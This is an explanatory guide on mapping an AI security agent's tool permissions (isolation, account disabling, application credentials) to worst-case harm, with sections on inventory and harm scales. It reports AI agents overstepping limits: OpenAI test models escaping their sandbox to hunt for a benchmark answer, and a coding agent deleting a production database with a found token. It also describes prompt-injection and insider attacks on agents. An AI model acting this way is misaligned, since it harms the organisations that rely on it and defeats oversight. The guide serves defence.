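# Mapping security-tool permissions to the worst harm each could do

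## What a permission-to-harm matrix is and why it assumes the worst

A permission-to-harm matrix is a table that a security team fills in before it lets an AI agent operate its tools. Each row lists one permission the agent's account could have, such as the right to cut a computer off the network, and the worst damage that permission makes possible. The team also records whether the agent may use the permission alone, needs a person's approval each time, or never gets it.

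Such teams usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Analysts spend much of their day on triage, sorting alerts into false alarms and cases that need action. When an alert is real, they work out how far the intruder got and then contain the attack, for instance by disabling a stolen account. They rely on three kinds of product. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each computer, reports suspicious activity and lets the SOC act on the machine remotely. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from many sources so that analysts can search them and raise alerts. An identity platform, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, holds user accounts and controls who may sign in.

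An agent joins this arrangement as one more account. Patel (2025) explains in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* that the chat window usually sits on top of a large language model, tools for querying the SIEM, the EDR and the ticketing system, and one or more service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. An administrator creates the service account, attaches permissions to it and gives the agent's software a secret key or token. When the model's output names an action, the software sends the request along with the token. In the simplest set-up, the product receiving the request checks only whether the token carries the permission, regardless of the reason for the request.

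Patel describes an agent at a large financial firm that went through HR and payroll data during a phishing investigation, because someone had asked it for full context on an employee and it had access to that data. He doesn't name the firm, so readers can't check the story, but the cause he gives is familiar. Teams grant broad roles for testing during pilot projects, and the roles are still in place six months later.

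Security people sort the resulting damage under three headings. Confidentiality harm means data reaches someone who should not have it, as when an intruder reads the finance director's mail. Integrity harm means data or settings stop being correct, as when a log loses entries or someone changes the EDR's settings so that it ignores the folder where the malware sits. Availability harm means people can no longer use a system, which defenders can cause themselves by isolating the wrong server. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST, the US standards body, used the same three headings to organise its proposed security controls for AI systems. The proposal covers single agents and groups of agents separately.

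### An invented company and twelve permissions

An invented company has 4,000 workstations, 300 servers, 5,000 user accounts and 12 administrators. Six of the servers are domain controllers, which handle sign-in for a Windows network. The company's SOC has one agent, which triages alerts and is allowed to contain threats. The SOC is considering twelve permissions for it.

| | Permission | What the SOC wants it for |
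|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read alerts and device inventory | Seeing what the tools have flagged, and on which machine |
| 2 | Search all logs | Tracing an intruder's steps across systems |
| 3 | Search and purge mail | Finding a phishing message in every mailbox and removing it |
| 4 | Close or edit alerts | Clearing false alarms from the queue |
| 5 | Isolate and release devices | Cutting a machine off the network and reconnecting it |
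| 6 | Run commands on devices | Collecting evidence or stopping a malicious program remotely |
| 7 | Add detection exclusions | Making the EDR skip a harmless file that keeps raising alerts |
| 8 | Block addresses, domains or files | Keeping machines away from an attacker's server or a known bad file |
| 9 | Disable and enable accounts | Locking a stolen account and restoring it later |
| 10 | Revoke sessions and reset passwords | Signing an intruder out and replacing a stolen password |
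| 11 | Wipe devices | Erasing a lost or ruined machine |
| 12 | Assign roles or add credentials to applications | Changing who holds administrative rights, or giving a program a new key |

All twelve permissions have a legitimate use, and a SOC that trusted its agent's judgement might grant most of them. The first reason for caution is what the agent reads.

### Hidden instructions and the confused deputy

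To triage an alert, the agent has to read log entries, file names and email bodies, and attackers write a fair amount of that text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which somebody puts instructions into text that a language model will process and the model follows them as though its operator had given them. In the indirect form, the attacker needs no access to the agent and only has to leave the text where an alert will lead the agent to it.

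In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C doubts that anything will reduce those odds to zero, and he advises wariness of any product whose seller claims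 to stop prompt injection outright.

Attackers using a trusted program's authority is an old problem under a new name. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into programs a machine could run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also choose where the compiler put its debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and Tymshare lost its billing information. The compiler is the confused deputy, a trusted program that used its own authority for someone else's ends.

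Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The output routine was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when somebody added the licence. To discover this in advance, they would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. I think this is the best short argument for a table with one row per permission, because the danger begins when a permission is granted, and that is also when somebody is in a position to look for it.

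Hardy's solution was to give the compiler two separate keys, one for its statistics file and one from the user for the debugging output, so that each write used the right authority. David C argues that a language model can't separate two sources of authority in this way and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". If the model can call tools, he writes, the worst an injection could do is the worst the attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

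An attacker doesn't need hidden text to misuse an agent's permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a company gives its patching agent broad write access to files. An insider adds an instruction to delete firewall logs to a routine request for updates, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

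### Why the ceiling counts for more than the average

Ordinary risk scoring multiplies how bad an event would be by how likely it is. This works well for disk failures, where past frequency is a decent guide to the future. For a permission in the hands of an agent, the sum has two parts. Let E be the harm the agent does in a normal year through its own mistakes, H the harm of the most damaging use the permission allows, and q the chance that somebody hostile gets to steer the agent during the year. Then

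expected harm = (1 − q) × E + q × H

As an example with made-up but modest numbers, suppose an agent uses permission 5, isolating devices, on 1,000 machines a year. It gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake loses somebody four hours of work, so E is 80 hours. An attacker who steers the agent would isolate all 4,000 workstations. If the company needs one eight-hour day to recover, H is 32,000 hours, not counting servers. The two parts are equal when q, the chance of a successful injection, is about one in 400. A SOC that estimates a higher chance should worry more about the worst-case harm than about the agent's error rate.

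Nobody knows q to anything like that precision, and a history without attacks is poor evidence for it, because attackers try when they find something worth the effort. The SOC can still rank its rows without knowing q. An injection reaches the agent as a whole, with all its permissions, so q is roughly the same in every row and can't change their order by much. Once the ceilings are far above the harm from everyday mistakes, the order of the rows is close to the order of H. A model's training may make q somewhat lower for a mass wipe than for a log search, because the model refuses the wipe more often, but refusal is a tendency of the model, and attackers work by manipulating those tendencies.

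The worst use of a permission doesn't require an attacker, either. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI gave its models a benchmark of hacking skill. The models got out of their test environment, in part by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a library of AI models, to look for the solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the usual safeguards, so the test is weak evidence about a commercial SOC agent in normal use. But it does mean that expecting no attackers isn't a good reason to leave the worst-case column blank.

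### Limits and reversibility

One objection to assuming the worst is that it forbids everything, because almost any permission looks terrible in hostile hands and a SOC receives hostile text all day. David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive for an office assistant, but applied strictly to an agent that reads attackers' log entries, it leaves the agent with no privileges, because the attackers have none. The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and it's hard to fit the containment of a live intrusion under that description. Addington points out in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* that requiring a person to review every decision has a drawback too, because the agent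 then only makes recommendations and the SOC loses the speed it wanted.

H depends on how the SOC configures the permission. Suppose a rule caps the agent at five isolated workstations at a time, and anything beyond that needs a person. The worst day would then mean 40 lost hours, half of what the agent's honest mistakes cause in a year. Or suppose there is no cap, but analysts would notice a mass isolation and reconnect everyone within half an hour. H then falls from 32,000 hours to 2,000. The cap limits reach, which is how much the permission can affect before someone stops it, and quick reconnection improves reversibility. With both, a SOC could reasonably grant a permission that had looked too dangerous, at least for workstations.

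The limit has to sit in ordinary software outside the model, as David C recommends, because a limit written only in the agent's instructions is open to the same injection as everything else. Reversing an action doesn't restore confidentiality, since an intruder who has read a mailbox still knows what was in it. For some rows, there may be no limit that lowers the ceiling enough while leaving the permission useful. In those cases, David C advises that if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

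The Australian directorate's July advice is less restrictive than May's joint guidance. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy as confidence grows, with human approval for high-impact actions and a way to reverse an agent's actions where necessary.

### Where the practice stands in late 2026

No standard appears to prescribe a permission-to-harm matrix. The six agencies accept its premise, writing that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk", but they also list the immaturity of the relevant standards among the things that make agents riskier. The most similar published matrix is Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, which he released in August 2026 and summarised for SANS, an institute that trains security staff. It has a row for each workflow, such as removing phishing mail, and records how independently the agent may take each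 kind of action within it. This suits a manager responsible for the workflow, but it is less suited to finding the worst case, because an injected agent has no reason to stay inside its workflow and one account's permissions may serve several workflows. Zeltser also lets agents earn autonomy through their track record, which is sensible, but a clean record provides evidence about E and not about H.

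Addington presented a prototype called Agent-Lock at a workshop in February 2026. He treats the agent as an untrusted operator and puts a layer of fixed rules between the agent and the SOC's tools.

Many organisations have no policy for using generative AI in security work. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 41% of organisations use it for security tasks under strict policy, 39% use it informally with no policy, and another 13% want to use it but don't yet. All 536 respondents work in organisations that already use AI or plan to, so the figures leave out organisations that have decided against it. The figures also cover any use of generative AI, including an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot, so they don't show how many organisations use agents with permissions. SANS (2026) lists fourteen sponsors for the survey, including Microsoft and Google, which is a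 reason to be careful with the adoption figures, though sponsors have no obvious reason to want the 39% figure to be high.

Bromiley's report also found that 7% of practitioners whose organisations use AI in security call the deployment fully autonomous. When he asked which decisions they would trust to AI without a person involved, 37% picked incident response. Yet 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier, and 54% said that no established frameworks exist for auditing AI. SANS separately surveyed SOCs and found that 79% use AI tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow, according to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page.

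## Listing what each permission allows

The invented company's table lists its twelve permissions under plain names, such as "isolate and release devices". Administrators can't grant permissions by those names, because each product has its own set of permissions, divided in its own way. Before the SOC can judge a worst case, it has to find out which permissions the agent's credential has and what each one allows.

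Suppose the company uses Microsoft Defender for Endpoint as its EDR and Entra ID as its identity platform. Defender's name for permission 5 is Machine.Isolate.

### Taking the inventory

The SOC starts by exporting the permissions the agent's credential holds. The project plan records only what somebody meant to grant, so it won't include leftover pilot roles like those Patel described. Appel, who writes about Microsoft security, gives two ways to get the export. One is the PowerShell script Export-MsIdAppConsentGrantReport, and the other is the permission filter in app governance, the part of Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps that keeps an inventory of apps. The agent's service account counts as an app in both tools.

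The export has to come from the company's own tenant, its private section of Microsoft's cloud. Appel shows why by simulating an attack by the Midnight Blizzard group, which used an old test application to reach Microsoft's corporate systems. An app in a test tenant requests Directory.ReadWrite.All, a permission to read and change the directory of users and groups, and an administrator in the production tenant approves the request. The app can then create groups in production, even though the test tenant still shows the permission as "not granted".

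The SOC's export needs to list the agent's permissions, its roles and everything it owns. Microsoft explains that an app can also get privileges by owning a resource or by holding a role, such as one of Entra's administrator roles. These roles reach beyond Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to work with most of Microsoft's cloud data. The SOC should also date the export, since vendors add permissions later.

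Some of the listed permissions will be unnecessary. Microsoft says its investigations found that apps fully use only 10% of their permissions, though it doesn't give the number of apps or the method. It distinguishes unused permissions, such as Files.ReadWrite.All on a calendar app that never touches files, from reducible ones, such as the same permission on an app that only reads files and could use Files.Read.All instead. Maester, a set of automated checks for Microsoft tenants, can report high-privilege permissions that an app holds but doesn't use. Those results need checking for a SOC agent, since a containment permission may go unused for months simply because nobody has broken in.

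The SOC then lists the operations each remaining permission allows, using the vendor's API reference (the manual for programs that call the product). Machine.Isolate allows four. Microsoft's *Isolate machine* covers three: full isolation, selective isolation (which restricts only some applications), and containment of devices that Defender doesn't manage. The fourth is release, which *Unisolate machine* covers and which needs the same permission.

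API references usually list the permissions for each operation, so to find out what one permission allows, the SOC has to look for every operation that accepts it. This can fail for Microsoft Graph because Microsoft says it may deliberately leave some of the most powerful permissions out of the tables for Entra operations. A permission missing from a table may therefore still work. *Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer*, a community site, shows the API calls each permission enables and the data it exposes.

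The list should also give the targets each permission covers. When a person signs in to isolate a device, Microsoft limits them to the device groups they can access. It states this limit only for tokens obtained with a user's credentials, and an agent working without a signed-in person uses its own token. Graph also distinguishes these cases. The delegated form of Files.Read.All lets an app read only the files its user can already read, while the application form lets it read every file in the organisation. For Machine.Isolate, the SOC should write "every device", including unmanaged ones, until a test shows a narrower limit.

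The SOC also records how many targets one call can affect. Defender's isolation API call takes a single device, but the agent may be using a script that accepts several. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *MicrosoftAtpIsolateMachine*, a script for the company's automation platform, accepts a comma-separated list of machines. Through a script like this, one request from the agent can isolate hundreds of devices, so the SOC should count targets per tool call as well as per API call.

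Microsoft allows 100 isolation calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. At that rate, an attacker steering the agent could isolate all 300 of the company's servers, including the six domain controllers, in three minutes. The hourly limit would pause the calls after 15 minutes, and isolating all 4,300 machines would take a little over two hours. Analysts who noticed within half an hour would find no more than 1,500 machines isolated, rather than the 4,000 in the earlier estimate. According to Microsoft's *Handling REST API errors*, a program that exceeds the limit gets an error and the number of seconds to wait before trying again, so the limit would slow a mass isolation but not prevent it.

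Rate limits count calls, so they are weak protection when one call can act on several targets. CrowdStrike, a rival EDR vendor, lets a program contain several devices in one call. Tines' *Getting connected to the CrowdStrike API* explains that each response includes the customer account's limit per minute and the calls remaining, so the SOC can find its own limit there. If it can't find a limit for a permission, it should enter "none".

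The last thing to record is the reverse of each action. Machine.Isolate also allows release, so an attacker who steers the agent can reconnect an infected machine during an incident. Release may also fail when the SOC needs it. Microsoft warns that a device behind a full VPN tunnel, which sends all its traffic through the company's network, loses contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated. The release command presumably uses the same connection, so someone might have to go to the machine.

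Some actions have no listed way to undo them. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists actions that reverse isolating a device and restricting code, but none that reverses offboarding, which removes a device from Defender. D3 Security's integration guide, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, lists a separate permission for offboarding, Machine.Offboard, so a SOC can at least withhold it.

### What a row should stand for

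Teams tend to think in workflows, but organizing the list that way would obscure which permission allows which harm. For example, a "phishing response" row would draw on at least permissions 2, 3 and 10. The harm from purging mail and the harm from resetting passwords would share a cell, so nobody could tell which permission to withhold. Removing permission 10 from that row would also achieve nothing if the workflow for stolen accounts still used it.

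A table with one row per action describes the harm more directly, since disabling an account locks somebody out. But several permissions can allow the same action. Appel notes that Microsoft has added a narrow permission, User.EnableDisableAccount.All, for work that used to rely on User.ReadWrite.All or Directory.ReadWrite.All. A SOC could mark "disable accounts" as forbidden, remove the narrow permission and leave an agent able to disable accounts through a broad one. The table would also be very long. Microsoft counts more than 4,000 APIs in Graph and more than 200 permissions, or roughly twenty APIs per permission.

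A row per permission matches what an administrator can actually withhold. Its weakness is that one permission can mix mild actions with dangerous ones, and CrowdStrike's version of device isolation is a good example. CrowdStrike's own documentation for its containment module requires a scope called Hosts: Write. CrowdStrike's *Hosts* page in the developer reference lists containment alongside five other actions that a program can take on a device:

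- lifting containment
- hiding the device
- unhiding it
- suppressing detections
- lifting that suppression

A guide to a PowerShell toolkit for CrowdStrike, hosted on Mintlify, gives Hosts: Write as the required permission for the whole set.

Hiding a device is meant for inactive or duplicate entries. CrowdStrike says it doesn't uninstall or switch off the sensor, but reporting of detections resumes only when someone unhides the device. So a SOC that grants Hosts: Write for containment also lets whoever steers the agent hide an infected machine's new detections from analysts. CrowdStrike lists permanent deletion of devices as a separate operation, and the SOC would have to check which scope that needs.

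The list works best with one row per permission, showing every action it allows. The SOC can then see that a permission named after containment also allows hiding. The rows don't show what two permissions can do together, so combinations need a separate check.

### A Graph permission that allows more than its name suggests

Microsoft names Graph permissions by resource, operation and constraint. Under that scheme, Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy lets a program read and change the applications it owns. A SOC might choose it for part of permission 12, so that the agent can replace a leaked key on an application it owns.

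According to Microsoft's reference to Graph permissions, the agent can do more than that. It can create new applications, and it can read, update and delete the ones it owns and change their secrets, which are the passwords that programs use to sign in. It can also list every application and service principal in the tenant, whoever owns them. A service principal is the account that represents an application inside a tenant, so the list shows an intruder which programs have accounts there. Microsoft notes that it allows this access, so it isn't a bug that will be fixed.

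The set of applications an agent owns can also grow. If an administrator makes the agent an owner of the payroll connector, the agent can change that connector's secret, but a review of the agent's permissions would show no change, so the export has to include ownership. Even so, OwnedBy is much narrower than Application.ReadWrite.All, which can let an agent act as other applications and use their privileges.

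Other names are vaguer. The permission for wiping a device in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, is DeviceManagementManagedDevices.PrivilegedOperations.All. Its short description mentions "user-impacting remote actions" but not wiping. Calendars.Read.All sounds like it gives access to everyone's appointments, but its description in the permissions explorer refers to work hours and locations.

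### Labels and hints

Existing privilege labels might save a SOC some of this work, but they would not cover every agent. App governance marks apps as high, medium or low privilege, and Appel says Microsoft decides the level. According to itelio's *Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps*, which reposts a Microsoft notice, a change due to roll out from late June 2026 bases the level on an app's Entra roles as well as its API permissions. The same change extends the inventory to all service principals except Microsoft's own apps and managed identities, which are accounts that Azure runs for programs hosted there. An agent that signs in with a managed identity would therefore have no label.

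The level helps people and other tools find apps that need a review, but it doesn't restrict what an app can do. It may measure the wrong thing for a SOC. In 2024, Microsoft's *Manage OAuth apps* described a similar permissions level as showing how much access an app has to data. By that measure, an agent that can isolate every computer in the company but read very little might look fairly harmless.

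Microsoft has another set of low, medium and high labels, which the customer's administrators assign to permissions. Microsoft's *Configure permission classifications* explains that administrators can use these labels in policies that set which permissions ordinary users may approve. But the labels cover only delegated permissions that don't need an administrator's consent. Application permissions always need that consent, so the labels can't restrict an agent that works under its own identity.

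Microsoft itself blocks some high-risk Graph permissions altogether for accounts created through Entra Agent ID, its identity system for AI agents, and returns an error when they are requested. A SOC that runs its agent as an ordinary service principal may not have this protection.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent's software discover and call tools offered by a separate program, the server. The server's author can label a tool with a read-only hint, meaning that it changes nothing, or a destructive hint, meaning that it may delete or overwrite things. Nothing in the protocol checks whether a hint is true, and under the specification the agent's software must treat hints as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Some software uses the hints to decide when to ask a person for confirmation, so a false read-only hint could let a tool make changes without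 confirmation.

An accurate hint can also mislead. CrowdStrike's *Hosts* page for its MCP server describes a tool that adds and removes grouping tags on devices. CrowdStrike warns that tags can determine which group a device belongs to, and so which security policies apply to it. A developer could truthfully label a tool that only added tags as non-destructive, even though it could move a server to a weaker policy.

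That page also shows why the inventory should start from the credential. Only the tag tool needs Hosts: Write, so a SOC that inventoried tools would list a minor editing function and miss that the credential can also contain and hide devices. The short tool list does limit what a prompt-injected model can do, provided the model has no other way to use the credential.

### Splitting a row that is too coarse

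Some permissions, such as permission 6 (running commands on devices), allow so many actions that listing them would take pages. Draghia faced this problem when he built Heimdall, an AI analyst that could use Real-Time Response, CrowdStrike's feature for running commands remotely. He sorted the commands into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only (20 commands) | cat (show a file), ps (list running programs), netstat (list network connections) | Always allowed |
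| Active (16 commands) | kill (stop a program), rm (delete a file), get (fetch a file), memdump (copy memory) | Needs a person's approval |
| Admin | runscript (run a script), reg delete (delete Windows settings) | Needs approval and elevated permissions |
| Blocked | clearev (clear event logs), encrypt (encrypt files) | Never allowed |

Splitting the row into four tiers is meaningful because ordinary Python code between the model and CrowdStrike enforces them. If the SOC only wrote the tiers into its matrix, the credential would still permit every command, and the row would have a single worst case. A row is worth splitting when something outside the model can block one part and allow the rest.

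Draghia's sorting has weaknesses that a SOC should fix before copying it. It requires approval for `get` but always allows `cat`, although either can reveal a private key stored in a small text file. The `env` command, which is also read-only, prints settings where programs often keep passwords. A read-only command leaves the machine unchanged but can still expose secrets. Draghia also points out that when an agent runs a script stored in CrowdStrike's cloud, his code has access to the command but not the script's contents. He relies on the approval and on people reviewing scripts before uploading them.

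The invented company would have to draw up its own tiers, because Defender's commands differ from CrowdStrike's.

### Three rows of the company's inventory

The SOC changes the company's original list as it works through the steps. Permission 12 combined assigning roles with adding credentials to applications, but Microsoft has separate permissions for the two, so the SOC splits the permission and calls the credentials part 12a. It hasn't established a rate limit for rows 9 and 12a, so it counts both as unlimited.

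| | Permission held | Actions inside | Targets | Targets per call | Rate limit | Opposite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Machine.Isolate (Defender) | Isolate fully or selectively; contain an unmanaged device; release | Every device, managed or not | One, or many through a wrapper script | 100 calls a minute, 1,500 an hour | Release, under the same permission; may not reach devices on a full VPN |
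| 9 | User.EnableDisableAccount.All (Graph) | Disable an account; enable an account | All 5,000 user accounts; a test must show whether this includes the 12 administrators | One | None entered | Enable, under the same permission |
| 12a | Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy (Graph) | Create applications; read, update and delete owned ones; change their secrets; list all applications and service principals | Changes: owned applications. Listing: the whole tenant | One per change; everything when listing | None entered | A new secret can replace a wrong one, but every program that uses it needs the new value |

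## Choosing a scale for harm

The inventory shows what someone steering the agent could do with each permission, but not how much damage that would cause. The SOC needs one scale for every row to compare a mass isolation with a search of every mailbox. It should set the scale before rating anything, because anyone who wants to keep a permission will be tempted to define "severe" in a way that excludes it.

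### The US government's three levels

The obvious scale to borrow is the one in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, which US federal agencies have to use for most of their systems.

| Level | Effect on the organisation | What that can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | It performs its primary functions, but noticeably less effectively |
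| Moderate | Serious | It performs its primary functions, but significantly less effectively |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | It can't perform one or more primary functions, or people die |

NIST rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately on these levels. When a system holds several types of information, it gets the highest rating among them for each of the three. NIST's example is a contracting system that holds sensitive bid documents and routine paperwork. The bid documents rate moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. The paperwork rates low on all three, so the system gets the same ratings as the bid documents.

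NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) introduced the rule that a system's overall rating is the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so one "high" makes it a high-impact system. NIST explains that the three objectives depend on each other, so a failure in one usually affects the others. This is true of a SOC agent's permissions too. Resetting a password changes a setting, which is an integrity matter, but whoever knows the new password can then read the account's mail.

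The single rating works for picking one of NIST's three sets of security controls for a system, but it works badly for deciding what an agent may do, because very different harms can get the same rating. Suppose an attacker steers the agent into isolating all 4,000 workstations, and analysts reconnect them within an hour. Nobody can do office work during that hour, so a careful rater could rate the harm high. Wiping the workstations is also high, but the company then spends days rebuilding them and loses every file that existed nowhere else. NIST's definitions mention the "extent and duration" of a disruption but put no number on either.

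The single rating also hides the kind of harm. An agent that can read every mailbox and one that can isolate every workstation may both rate high, although the SOC would guard against them differently. The matrix therefore has three ratings per row, each based on reach and reversibility.

Reach should be measured in people, because device counts can mislead. Isolating the six domain controllers affects only six machines but could stop most of the company from signing in. For reversibility, Zeltser asks whether someone can undo an action faster than the damage spreads, so the scale should record how long the undo takes, not just whether it is possible.

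### Five classes of action

Zeltser sorts everything an agent does into five classes and lets a manager set the agent's independence separately for each.

| Class | What the agent does | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Queries logs, tickets or mailboxes | Changes nothing, but can expose sensitive data |
| Write | Changes something that it can change back | Recoverable at a price, once someone notices |
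| Send | Communicates with anyone outside its own team | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Commits money, credits or cloud capacity | The budget may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Removes something that only a saved copy or a rebuild can bring back | Possibly permanent |

Most containment actions are either writes or deletes, and Zeltser has a test for telling them apart. The SOC lists every change the action makes and asks whether the agent could undo each one in the same system, with the authority it already has. If there is any change the agent couldn't undo, the action is a delete. Restoring from a backup or a quarantine store doesn't count as undoing, because somebody had to save the copy beforehand.

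Zeltser counts isolating a device as a write because the agent can reconnect it from the same product. But Microsoft warns about full VPN tunnels. If the release command can't reach a laptop behind one, the agent can't undo the isolation, so isolating that laptop is a delete by Zeltser's test. The company would have to find out how many of its laptops connect this way.

Killing a process counts as a delete even if the process restarts automatically, because the contents of its memory are lost for good. If the process belongs to an attacker, that memory may be the only evidence of what the attacker did. Quarantining a file also counts as a delete, because the EDR moves the file to a store and erases it after a set number of days. After that, only a saved copy can restore it.

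The classes record whether the agent can reverse an action and leave out the action's size, which Zeltser has managers judge separately. As a result, quarantining one file on one laptop lands in a stricter class than isolating every server. Zeltser counts granting a permission as a write because the agent can remove the permission again, though he notes that removal doesn't undo what the holder did in the meantime.

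The larger difficulty is that the test depends on what the agent can undo. In the worst case an attacker is steering the agent, and the SOC should first switch off its credential. It then matters whether a person can undo the action from another account, and how long that takes. Both tests usually give the same result. But if permission 9, disabling accounts, covers the company's 12 administrators, the agent could lock out the people who would re-enable everyone else. The original test would still class disabling an account as a write, but recovery might have to wait for an emergency account that nobody has used in a year.

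Zeltser also classifies actions without regard to safeguards. Purging mail counts as a delete even if the company keeps recoverable copies of purged messages, and he accounts for those copies in a separate column for remaining risk. He argues that if safeguards could change the class, a team could downgrade any dangerous action by adding a recovery feature. The label would then be wrong if that feature failed.

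*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) criticises the same problem in a common engineering method of failure analysis, which sharply lowers a fault's score if the fault is easy to detect, even though it is just as dangerous. The risk of attack strengthens Zeltser's case, because an attacker who steers an agent may be able to switch off a safeguard.

Applying the rule to ratings as well as classes, though, would discard useful information. A cap on how many workstations the agent can isolate greatly reduces the worst case, and a scale that ignored this would push the SOC to refuse nearly everything. Zeltser himself allows the agent more independence when deletions are recoverable. The company therefore rates each row twice. The first rating excludes any safeguard the SOC built, but counts the vendor's own undo command if it works for every route the agent could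 take. The second includes a safeguard only if somebody has tested it and the agent's credential can't alter it.

### When undo depends on the route

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, founder Jer Crane said the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. A single API call removed the database in nine seconds, along with, by Crane's account, the backups stored with it. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That reply is weak evidence about why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible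 explanation for almost anything.

In Railway's own description of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. The API carried out deletions immediately, with no way to undo them, whereas someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. The token's broad access and the irreversible deletion both matter for a harm scale.

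Abdelwahab wrote for Railway after the incident, but the company had described the difference between API and dashboard deletion before it changed anything. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026), a customer, asked for help on Railway's forum after deleting the wrong volume through the API on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard, and that the API documentation warned of this. A SOC would have rated the permission correctly from the API reference, but not from trying the delete button on the dashboard.

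The "permanent" loss turned out to be reversible. Crane thought the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway recovered the data. He adds that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Customers can't count on such help, though, since the employee who answered antjanlaban offered none.

Railway has since closed the gap by keeping volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 1 May 2026). Under Zeltser's test, the new version could be classed as a write, because the agent can presumably cancel the deletion with the same token, or as a delete, because the waiting period is a safeguard that the vendor might remove. Either way, a row rated in March would have been out of date by May.

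Because of this case, the company rates an action by the least reversible method the agent's credential allows, regardless of what the console lets a person do. For permission 3, that means checking whether the API can permanently erase mail even if the console's purge button leaves a copy. The company also considers how long people need to notice the action. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour recovery window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone who works Monday to Friday has looked.

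### What is wrong with risk matrices

Reach and time to restore still have to be converted into a rating. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a colour or priority in each cell. Two fairly different criticisms of it are relevant here.

One problem with risk matrices is that their categories are coarse, so very different risks can end up in the same cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe, it can do worse than picking at random. Cox also points out that people have to judge which category a hazard belongs in, so two users may rate the same risk in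 opposite ways.

Krisper retells an example from Cox and his colleagues in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but each one-ounce spill would count as negligible damage, so the first leak would be rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

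Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry behind such errors. If risk is likelihood times impact, points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. The edges of the cells are vertical and horizontal, so the curve has to cut through cells, and some of the risks in a "high" cell are smaller than some of those in the "medium" cell beside it.

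The other complaint is that many organisations number their categories and multiply the numbers. Krisper objects that a rank gives only an order, so the product means nothing. The error is easy to miss because 3 × 2 looks like a valid calculation, while "high" times "moderate" does not. Suppose the SOC ranked reach and reversibility from 1 to 4. Isolating the whole company for a few minutes might score 4 × 1, and locking one department out for a day might score 2 × 2, which is a tie. If the ranks were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, another common scheme that Krisper lists, the same actions would score 8 and 4.

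The permission-to-harm matrix leaves out likelihood, which avoids the errors that come from combining it with impact. It still has coarse categories, vague definitions and arbitrary boundaries, and a tiny change in an estimate near a boundary can move a row up or down a whole level.

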